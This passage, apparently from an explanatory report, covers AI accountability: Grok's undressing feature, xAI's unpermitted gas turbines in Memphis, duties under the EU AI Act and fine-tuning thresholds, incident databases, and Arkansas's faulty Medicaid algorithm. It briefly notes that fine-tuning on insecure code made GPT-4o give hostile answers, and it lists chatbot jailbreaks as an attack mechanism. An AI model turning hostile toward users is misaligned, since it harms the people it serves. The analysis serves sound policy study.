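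But the January restrictions show that X and xAI had the power to prevent the harm. They limited the feature within two weeks of its launch, without needing a regulator, an app store or a victims' group to do it for them, and they could have done the same in December. Users who asked for illegal images also deserve blame, but that does not excuse the companies. Carmakers have to design for foreseeable misuse even when the law or a contract forbids that misuse, and undressing strangers was an easily foreseeable use of this feature.

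Other contributors should therefore have duties that don't reduce those of X and xAI. For example, an app store might have to act within a set time after a warning, while X remained answerable for launching the feature. Outside experts also need a defined role. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise, and the city built its model anyway. A victims' organisation that tested an image editor before release would be in the same position unless the company had to publish its reasons for overruling the advice or a regulator could delay the launch.

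## Gas turbines in Memphis and harm before a model is used

xAI trains and runs Grok in data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Since 2024 it has powered them partly with gas turbines, whose exhaust reaches people who may never have used the chatbot. The cause lies in the computing infrastructure, and the pollution began before the models trained there had any users. Neither Grok nor the turbines needed to malfunction for this to happen.

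### Why xAI brought its own power

When a company trains a large model, tens of thousands of chips work on parts of the same calculation, exchange results and start the next step together. They do this day and night for weeks. If the power fails, the whole run stops and engineers must restart it from the last saved copy. Chips also lose value quickly as newer ones come out, so leaving them idle while waiting for electricity is expensive.

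xAI chose an empty factory in southwest Memphis in March 2024 and had its first data centre there, Colossus 1, running by July. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned guide to the permits and lawsuits, gives figures for the electricity. xAI planned to go from 100,000 chips to at least a million, which the guide estimates would take 1,000 to 1,500 megawatts (MW). At that rate, the first 100,000 chips needed 100 to 150 MW. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), could supply 50 MW by August 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which generates the region's electricity, approved another 150 MW in November, but xAI first had to build a substation to receive it.

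Turbines on trailers were a faster way to get power. By August 2024 xAI had 16 of them, with a combined capacity of about 105 MW, roughly enough to cover the shortfall. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, later told the city council that the limit on grid power was "a physics problem, not a political problem". Other technology companies have also chosen gas turbines, and Gizmodo reports that the AI boom has caused a surge in demand for them.

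### Turbines and permits

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 over a second group of turbines, in Southaven, Mississippi. They power Colossus 2, a data centre about a mile away on the Tennessee side of the state line. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) and the guide give these figures for nitrogen oxides (NOx), the main pollutant in dispute:

| Site | Turbines | Capacity | NOx per year |
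|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, peak in spring 2025, no permit | 35 | 421 MW | 1,000–2,100 tons possible |
| Memphis, permit of July 2025 | 15 | not given | 87 tons allowed |
| Southaven, April 2026, no permit | 27 | 495 MW | about 1,700 tons possible |
| Southaven, permit of March 2026 | 41 | 1,200 MW | 423 tons allowed |

The Southaven permit covers a permanent plant with different turbines, not the 27 already running. xAI kept adding turbines without permits even after the NAACP sued. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that regulators' emails showed 59 by July 2026. The number peaked at 69, according to The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*. Campbell (2026) reported at the end of July, in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, that the company expected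 to need another year to remove them all.

### From megawatts to tons

A power plant's annual emissions equal its capacity times the hours it runs times the pollution it emits per unit of electricity. The permit for the permanent Southaven plant limits NOx emissions to 423 tons a year (US tons of 2,000 pounds). If the plant's 1,200 MW of turbines ran at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would generate about 10.5 million megawatt-hours, and the limit would equal 0.081 pounds of NOx per megawatt-hour.

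At this rate, the 27 turbines without a permit would emit

495 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.081 pounds ÷ 2,000 ≈ 175 tons a year.

The NAACP's estimate of 1,700 tons is almost ten times higher. The comparison assumes that both plants run at full power all year and that the permit's limit was calculated on the same basis. If the limit instead assumed the permanent plant would run at 60% of capacity, its rate would be higher and the gap would be about sixfold.

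Most of the difference comes from selective catalytic reduction, which passes exhaust over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. According to the complaint, 14 of the 27 turbines had this equipment and the other 13, which were mostly larger, did not. The 14 are the same model as the 15 turbines covered by the Memphis permit, which allows each to emit about 5.8 tons a year. If the 14 perform equally well, they account for only about 81 of the 1,700 tons, and the 13 without catalysts account for the rest.

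The turbines may not have run all the time. A thermal image from October 2025 showed that at least nine of the 18 then on site were running. But federal law requires the strictest type of permit for any plant with the *potential* to emit 250 tons a year. The 27 turbines would have had to stand idle about 85% of the time to actually emit less than that.

### What the evidence shows about health

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone, which aggravates asthma and other lung diseases. The turbines also emit carbon monoxide, cancer-causing formaldehyde, and fine particles, which studies have linked to heart attacks and early death in people who are already ill. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines could emit 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement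 from one of the groups representing the NAACP, gives larger figures for October 2026, including more than 5,000 tons of NOx. All of these figures are for what the turbines could emit, not measurements of the air that residents breathe.

A 2025 petition reported that four of the five regional air monitors around Memphis had recorded ozone above the federal standard. This makes additional NOx more worrying, but it doesn't show how much of the ozone came from xAI. The number of high-ozone days in the county around Southaven had been rising since 2019, five years before the first turbine arrived. Ozone also forms gradually as exhaust drifts and reacts in sunlight, so a reading at one monitor doesn't show where the ozone came from.

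The residents in the complaint describe worry, noise and changed habits. A nurse living less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night, and a couple with a family history of lung trouble invite relatives over less often. The complaint does not allege that the turbines caused a particular diagnosed illness. To estimate the health effects, researchers would need measurements near the site, a model of how the wind spreads the exhaust, and hospital records from before and after the turbines arrived, compared with records from similar places.

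xAI would have had to produce some of that evidence if it had applied for the strictest type of permit, which requires an applicant to show through air modelling that its plant will not cause or worsen a breach of federal standards. The company instead treated the turbines as exempt. According to the guide, the Memphis permit required neither such modelling nor continuous monitoring of NOx. The permit limits emissions over 12 months, so the turbines could comply even if they polluted heavily on hot afternoons, when ozone forms fastest. A draft permit for a nearby TVA plant, by contrast, includes three-hour limits.

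### The cases for and against the turbines

The data centres appeal to Memphis because they bring investment, which can create jobs and tax revenue. xAI also promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would reduce its use of the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. A local group put that use at 1.3 million gallons a day. Elon Musk later said the plant would wait until Colossus 2 was complete, and the mayor publicly urged xAI to finish the plant. The company also said its equipment would make the Memphis site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The calculation above gives that claim some support, but only for the turbines with permits, and xAI received those permits after a year of operating without one.

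Residents reply that they bear the harms of a project they had little say in. The Memphis site is in an industrial area that already has a refinery and a steelworks, next to Boxtown, a neighbourhood that freed slaves founded in 1863. Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the Southaven turbines are Black. Nine schools are within three miles. Justin Pearson, who represents part of Memphis in the state legislature, said that "the amount of tax money is not worth our lives".

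The jobs and taxes don't settle the dispute, because xAI could have built the same data centres with cleaner turbines or waited for permits. xAI gained time by installing the first Southaven turbines in August 2025, seven months before the permit for the permanent plant came. That time was valuable to a company competing with OpenAI and Google, but xAI got most of the benefit, while people living near the turbines breathed the exhaust.

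### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

In both states, regulators let the turbines run without permits by classifying them with vehicles and construction machinery. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, decided that temporary turbines of any size were "nonroad engines". Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt if they stayed on their trailers and left the site within 12 months.

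The NAACP argues that the federal definition of a stationary turbine explicitly includes one mounted on a vehicle, as long as it doesn't propel itself while working. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that, according to the guide, treats portable turbines as stationary if they are in long-term use at one site.

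A county board never ruled on the merits of the first challenge, the NAACP's appeal over the Memphis turbines. In December 2025 it voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal because xAI said it had already removed the turbines that lacked permits. By then xAI had been relying on a similar exemption in Southaven for four months.

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the federal case and have it dismissed, citing national security. The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could take part but could not end the case on its own. According to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026), the department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the case on its own.

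On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the court did not have to follow the Mississippi regulator's view (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes the ruling as a finding that the plant's construction likely broke the state's air rules. The ruling is a serious setback for xAI's main defence, but it only lets the case continue and does not decide liability.

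The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, so for a company of this size an order to stop the turbines would matter more than the fine.

In November, Mississippi's regulator upheld its own permits for the permanent plant after two days of testimony (The Daily Memphian, *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*). Residents have also sued xAI and SpaceX over noise that they say lowers the value of their homes (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). The companies reply that several of these claims rest on "flawed legal theories" (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*).

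### Who decided what

| Contributor | What it decided | What it left unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | To run turbines before getting permits, many of them without catalysts | The effect on local air |
| MLGW and TVA | How much grid power to supply, and when | How xAI would cover the rest |
| Shelby County Health Department | In July 2025, to permit 15 turbines and to exempt temporary ones | Whether federal law allowed the exemption |
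| Mississippi's regulators | To exempt the first turbines and permit 41 others | Emission limits for the exempt turbines |
| EPA | To clarify the federal rule in January 2026 | Enforcement against xAI |
| Federal court | That the case could proceed and the turbines were not mobile | Whether xAI is liable, and the remedy |

xAI could have prevented most of the NOx on its own by fitting catalysts or delaying the data centres. The regulators could have required either. Residents could speak at hearings, but in February 2026 nobody at the hearing on the permanent Southaven plant spoke in favour, and the permit board approved it unanimously three weeks later. Memphis council members told MLGW that they had first heard of the project from the press, much as Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check after years of work.

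### Why rules on models miss this harm

Testing Grok for bias, flattery and dangerous knowledge does not measure air quality in Southaven. Even a perfectly safe model would need the same electricity. Rules that apply when a company releases a model come too late to prevent pollution from training, because the turbines are already running while the model is being trained.

California's SB 53 covers some risks before release, but only those of very large harm from a single incident. It doesn't cover pollution that slightly raises the risk of asthma for hundreds of thousands of people over several years, and incident databases rarely record such diffuse harm either. The sites also belong to subsidiaries rather than to xAI, the company known for the model. MZX Tech owns the Southaven plant, and CTC Property holds the Memphis permit.

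Air-quality law fits the problem much better because it regulates the turbine whatever the electricity is for, though in this case it was weakly enforced. Requiring AI developers to publish the energy used in training would help researchers compare models, but it would not show whether the electricity came from a turbine without a catalyst near a school.

### The dispute beyond Memphis

Opposition to data centres has become a national issue in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so the opposition extends well beyond people who can hear or smell a power plant.

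Local opposition has limits because pollution crosses town and state lines, while officials answer to their own residents. Memphis residents who breathe exhaust from the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, cannot vote there.

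## How the EU AI Act divides duties among contributors

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties to the companies along an AI supply chain, from the developer of a model to the organisation that uses the finished system. It entered into force in August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable and some of the duties.

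The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and general-purpose models according to their capability. It bans a few uses and sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if Annex III lists its use, such as recruiting staff, judging who is eligible for public benefits or triaging emergency patients. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under the laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts and medical devices.

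### The roles

Suppose a Canadian company builds the triage tool from the opening example on an American company's general-purpose model. The American company is the provider of the model. The Canadian company is the provider of the tool, and also a downstream provider because the tool contains a model. A Belgian firm that first puts the tool on the EU market under the Canadian company's name is the importer. A reseller that passes it on to hospitals is a distributor, and the hospital is the deployer.

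| Role | Main duties | Articles | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform those who build on it; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | 53, 55 | Yes |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data, design for human oversight, monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents | 9–17, 72, 73 | Not in practice |
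| Importer | Check that the provider has assessed and documented the system | 23 | No |
| Distributor | Check the safety marking and instructions; stop selling a system that seems not to comply | 24 | No |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report problems | 26 | No |

One company can have several roles, as OpenAI does when it builds ChatGPT on its own models. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no role under the Act, because Article 2(10) exempts them from deployers' duties, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most users who asked Grok to undress a stranger in a photo therefore broke no duty under the Act, though they may have broken other laws.

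### From design to operation

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks throughout the system's life. Irigoyen and colleagues break this down into identifying risks, estimating those from foreseeable misuse, reducing them through design, and testing the result. The provider must also consider what its users know and what training they need.

Article 10 requires training and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The triage tool's developer would have had to check whether its records resembled the patients the tool would be used on, which should have revealed that most patients aged 75 or over were missing. The hospital has a smaller duty because, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer is responsible for the quality of input data only to the extent that it controls the data.

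The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as records of ethnic origin or health, when this is necessary to find and correct bias. Before the change, only providers of high-risk systems could do so. The new article helps with a problem Amsterdam faced, since nobody can test whether a model treats a group fairly without knowing who belongs to it. But for deployers, and for systems outside the high-risk category, it creates no duty to look for bias.

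The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the hospital. Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that a nurse can understand its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose someone with the competence, training and authority to do so. Both duties are needed, because a clear override button is of little use to a nurse who has 60 patients waiting and a manager who objects to overrides, and even a well-trained nurse can't correct a score that is shown without an explanation.

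After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs. This duty best fits the triage tool's age gap because it could combine the hospital's records with the developer's knowledge of the model. Deployers must also monitor the system, but based on the provider's instructions. If the developer never thought about age, it probably won't have instructed the hospital to compare age groups.

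Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to give downstream providers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this includes the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data sources. The duty protects trade secrets, and it does not apply to openly released models unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

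These rules extend the accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues described by only one step. The Canadian developer learns about the American model, but the hospital learns only what the developer includes in its instructions.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require a malfunction, so harm from an undesirable system property can count.

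Suppose an older patient suffers a lasting injury after the triage tool scores her too low. Once the hospital identifies this as a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report as soon as it establishes that a causal link between the tool and the injury is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

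If the hospital can't reach the developer, the hospital takes over the duty to report. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that under the Commission's draft guidance, this would happen after 24 hours without an answer.

The developer must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule may slow repairs slightly, but a quick fix can destroy evidence. If the developer retrained the triage tool on the full records and deleted the old version, nobody could confirm how the old version had scored the injured patient.

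The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority that receives reports from ten hospitals can notice that the injured patients are all over 75, a pattern that a single hospital may have too few cases to see. But the system depends on somebody suspecting the tool, and when a patient gets worse in a crowded waiting room, the staff have many likelier explanations.

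### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for products under Annex I. A triage tool can fall into both groups, since it is on the Annex III list and may also be a medical device. The Omnibus specifies which assessment procedure such a system must follow, but does not expressly state which date applies.

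The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, so the rules on monitoring after sale (Article 72) and incident reporting (Article 73) have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, they concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is postponed. The sensible reading is that they have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

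Some systems will stay exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. According to a recital to the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells a single copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged product for years. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so a city with a model like Smart Check would be exempt only until then.

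Several other parts of the Act do apply:

- The original bans have applied since February 2025, along with a duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the Omnibus has since weakened.
- The duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.
- Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, began in August 2026.
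- On 2 December 2026 the new bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material began, and providers of older image and text generators had to start marking their output as artificial.

The EU justified the delay by saying that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

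The Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were ready, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so companies know when the rules start but not how to meet them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus was largely cosmetic and delayed the rules without fixing what she sees as the Act's real faults, overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Her criticism of the delay is persuasive even for readers who want strict rules, because the delay leaves job applicants and benefit claimants without protection that was due in August 2026.

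### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it (Articles 91 to 93).

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying model, and over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, such as Grok on X. Exceptions include products covered by Annex I. For systems under its authority, the AI Office may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that ignores its orders.

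National authorities supervise most other systems and most deployers. If a Spanish company builds recruitment software on Claude and a German employer uses it, the AI Office supervises Anthropic's model, while a Spanish authority may supervise the software company and a German authority the employer. If a national authority suspects a breach in an area the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

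In July 2026 the Commission opened a complaints channel under Article 89(2) of the Act, through which downstream providers can report a model provider that withholds information. They can't complain anonymously. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but a small company may still hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends.

### How a customer becomes a provider

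A customer can change a system so much that its original maker no longer knows how it behaves. Article 25 deals with this by moving the provider's duties to whoever made the change. It applies when a company

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, or
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

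A hospital that instructed an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients would meet the third condition. It would then have to manage risks, check data and have the system assessed, like a company that builds triage tools. Few hospitals could do that, so the rule works partly as a deterrent.

The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus specified that the original provider has to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It also made refusal punishable by a fine. But the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can put that statement in its terms of use, and many will. This is fair to a company that does not want to be involved in medical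 decisions, but it leaves the hospital with full responsibility for the system and the least information about it.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models.

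The law defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### One third of the original training

Article 25 concerns systems, not models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's general-purpose model. The Commission filled this gap with guidelines dated 18 July 2025 (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*). Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. It then has to document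 only its changes and new training data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act.

A rough calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training a language model takes about

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. Suppose that a model has 200 billion weights and took 10²⁵ operations to train, which corresponds to about 8.3 trillion tokens. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that computation, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

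A company now fine-tunes all the model's weights on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them once. That makes 3 million tokens, so the fine-tuning takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold is about 930,000 times this amount. The company would need about 5.6 billion examples to cross it. The gap is so large that the exact assumptions matter little. Even if the model had ten times as many weights for the same original training, and the company went through its examples ten times, the threshold would still be about 9,300 times the amount used.

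Yet fine-tuning on just 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give hostile answers to unrelated questions. The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. The Commission's threshold has practical merits, because a company can work out in advance whether the full provider duties apply to it, and most fine-tuning is harmless. A test based on behaviour would be harder to apply, since companies would have to agree on what to measure. A reasonable compromise would keep the high threshold for full provider duties but require every company that distributes a fine-tuned model to keep basic training records and run basic tests.

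Companies below the threshold still have some duties. If they build the model into a high-risk system, they are the provider of that system and will have to test its accuracy and robustness. The gap concerns fine-tuned models that a company puts in an ordinary product, such as a shopping assistant, or passes on for others to use.

### One responsible party or several

The Act's division of duties reflects the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose that 50 hospitals buy the triage tool. The developer can compare the tool's results by age group for €5,000. Each hospital would need to spend €3,000 to do the same with its own records, for a total of €150,000, so it is cheaper to give the duty to the developer. An injured patient also knows whom to ask when one party is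 responsible.

But the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost differs from one harm to the next, as the triage tool's age gap and the hospital's staffing cuts show. It may also be impossible to tell in advance which party that is, because the answer depends on a cause nobody has found yet. Two imperfect checks can also be worth paying for. If the developer's test finds 80% of serious faults and the hospital's monitoring finds half of the rest, together they find 90%.

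When several parties share duties, each may wait for another to act, as happened to some extent with Grok, and the law needs extra paperwork to connect them. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, extracted 87 requirements from Articles 9 to 15 and had four raters with a background in AI sort them. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete data. Most required companies to set up a process or write a document. Those requirements can still be useful, since a good risk-management process may uncover a danger that no legislator thought of, but a company could produce every document and still sell a biased tool.

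The best arrangement is probably to make one party responsible for each precaution and require the others to tell that party what they know. The Act roughly follows this arrangement. The provider has most of the duties because it controls the design, and the deployer has those that depend on staff and local conditions. The arrangement is weakest where a company can opt out of sharing information, as the chatbot company can by adding a sentence to its terms of use.

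### Who pays when a component is defective

The AI Act penalises companies that neglect their duties, but it does not provide compensation for the people they harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

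The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own device or as an online service. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed in the lawsuits that families have brought against OpenAI in California. The directive does not treat pure information as a product, however, so it remains unclear whether it covers a chatbot's dangerous answer. The company could argue that the answer is information, while a claimant would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it.

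Under Article 8, if a company builds a defective component into its product and the component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim against the company or the component's maker. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so a patient with €100,000 in damages could recover the full amount from either the triage tool's developer or the supplier of a faulty model inside it. The two companies would then have to divide the cost between themselves. The supplier is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the developer's instructions.

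Under this arrangement, the patient does not have to trace the fault through the supply chain. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if a company refuses. Courts must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could serve as such rules once they start to apply in December 2027.

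Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company whose fine-tune falls 930,000 times below the Commission's threshold might therefore have no duties as a model provider but still have to pay for an injury the fine-tune caused.

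The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. A patient harmed when the triage tool failed could sue under it, but a welfare applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not. The directive also does not cover a hospital that merely uses a defective tool badly. Patients have to sue the hospital under national law, usually by proving fault. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier when AI was involved.

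### Which risks the law reaches

According to a recital to the Omnibus, the high-risk rules address the risks of bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These are mostly undesirable properties and malfunctions, and the Act should cover them well for the uses in Annexes I and III once its rules apply. It assigns duties at nearly every stage, and several of them would have exposed the faults in the triage tool and in Smart Check.

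The Act is harder to apply to flattery because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques only in serious cases, and the systemic-risk duties apply only to the most capable models. The Act barely covers ordinary faults in serving a model, such as the misrouted requests to Claude, unless they cause a serious incident. Because the Act exempts research, it is unclear whether its duties extend to harm during testing.

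The Act provides the least coverage of negative impacts that result from a system's success or from the resources it uses. No article prevents an employer from replacing staff with software that works, such as a hospital cutting nursing jobs after it buys an accurate triage tool. Model providers must record how much energy training used, but they show the figure to the AI Office only on request, and the Act does not limit how much energy they can use.

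## What incident records and expert surveys show

Court papers, source code or company reviews document the systems and incidents described so far. These records make causes easier to trace, but well-documented cases may not be typical. Incident databases cover far more events in much less detail. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive of mostly journalistic reports, held more than 1,200 incidents and near misses by October 2025.

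### Six ways in which harm comes about

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, used this archive to study how AI harms people in practice. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published the study, had already reviewed more than 200 incidents in depth, tracing the chain of events from the system's behaviour to the harm. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in these chains. Those incidents were not a random sample, and the archive had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the mechanisms against 200 incidents drawn at random.

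The first three mechanisms in the table are intentional and the other three are not. The last column gives the nearest match among malfunctions, undesirable properties and negative impacts:

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps that undress people in photographs | Impact without a fault |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's intentions | Hateful speech in celebrities' cloned voices | Impact, sometimes through a property |
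| Attack | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards | Property that the attacker exploits |
| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased results | Wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition | Malfunction or property |
| Failure of human oversight | A person does not catch the system's mistakes | Drivers who trust driver assistance too much | None |
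| Integration harm | A working system does harm in its setting | Software that gave Starbucks staff erratic shifts | Impact without a fault |

Hoffmann's categories only loosely match malfunctions, undesirable properties and negative impacts, because they sort incidents by how the harm came about, and every incident that harmed somebody is a negative impact. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Allowing for sampling error, its share of the whole database is probably between 38% and 51%. But this category combines malfunctions with undesirable properties, so it doesn't show how often a bug was to blame. It includes both software with plain errors and COMPAS, the program that overstated black defendants' risk of reoffending.

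In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether a tool was built to do harm or was misused, because outsiders seldom know which model a product contains. The distinction affects the remedy, because a government can ban a tool built to do harm, but banning a general image generator would also affect people who use it harmlessly.

Most incidents in the sample were unintentional. This result depends partly on Hoffmann's decision to treat harm in borderline cases as unintended unless there was evidence to the contrary.

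Integration harm is the mechanism least likely to show up when a system is tested on its own. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. Over the next six years, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, doubling the number of such dispatches. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to make an arrest. As with the hospital that cut its nurses, the harm came from the system's effect on staff time.

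### Miscalculated care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for home care for people with disabilities through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The state introduced an algorithm that calculated each person's hours of care from the answers to a health questionnaire. Many people's hours fell drastically, although their health and needs had not changed since the previous year's assessment.

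Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. It mishandled serious conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, so it had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

The program probably departed from the rules it was meant to apply, which would make this a technical malfunction. Testing could have revealed it. A tester could have invented a patient with cerebral palsy, worked out the correct hours by hand and compared them with the program's output. The agency could also have compared everyone's old and new hours and looked into the largest cuts.

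The error may not explain every cut. Up to four in five recipients got the hours that the formula was supposed to give them. If their hours also fell, the cause was a decision about how much care to allot for each answer, and correcting the program would not have restored those hours. That part of the harm would be a negative impact without a malfunction.

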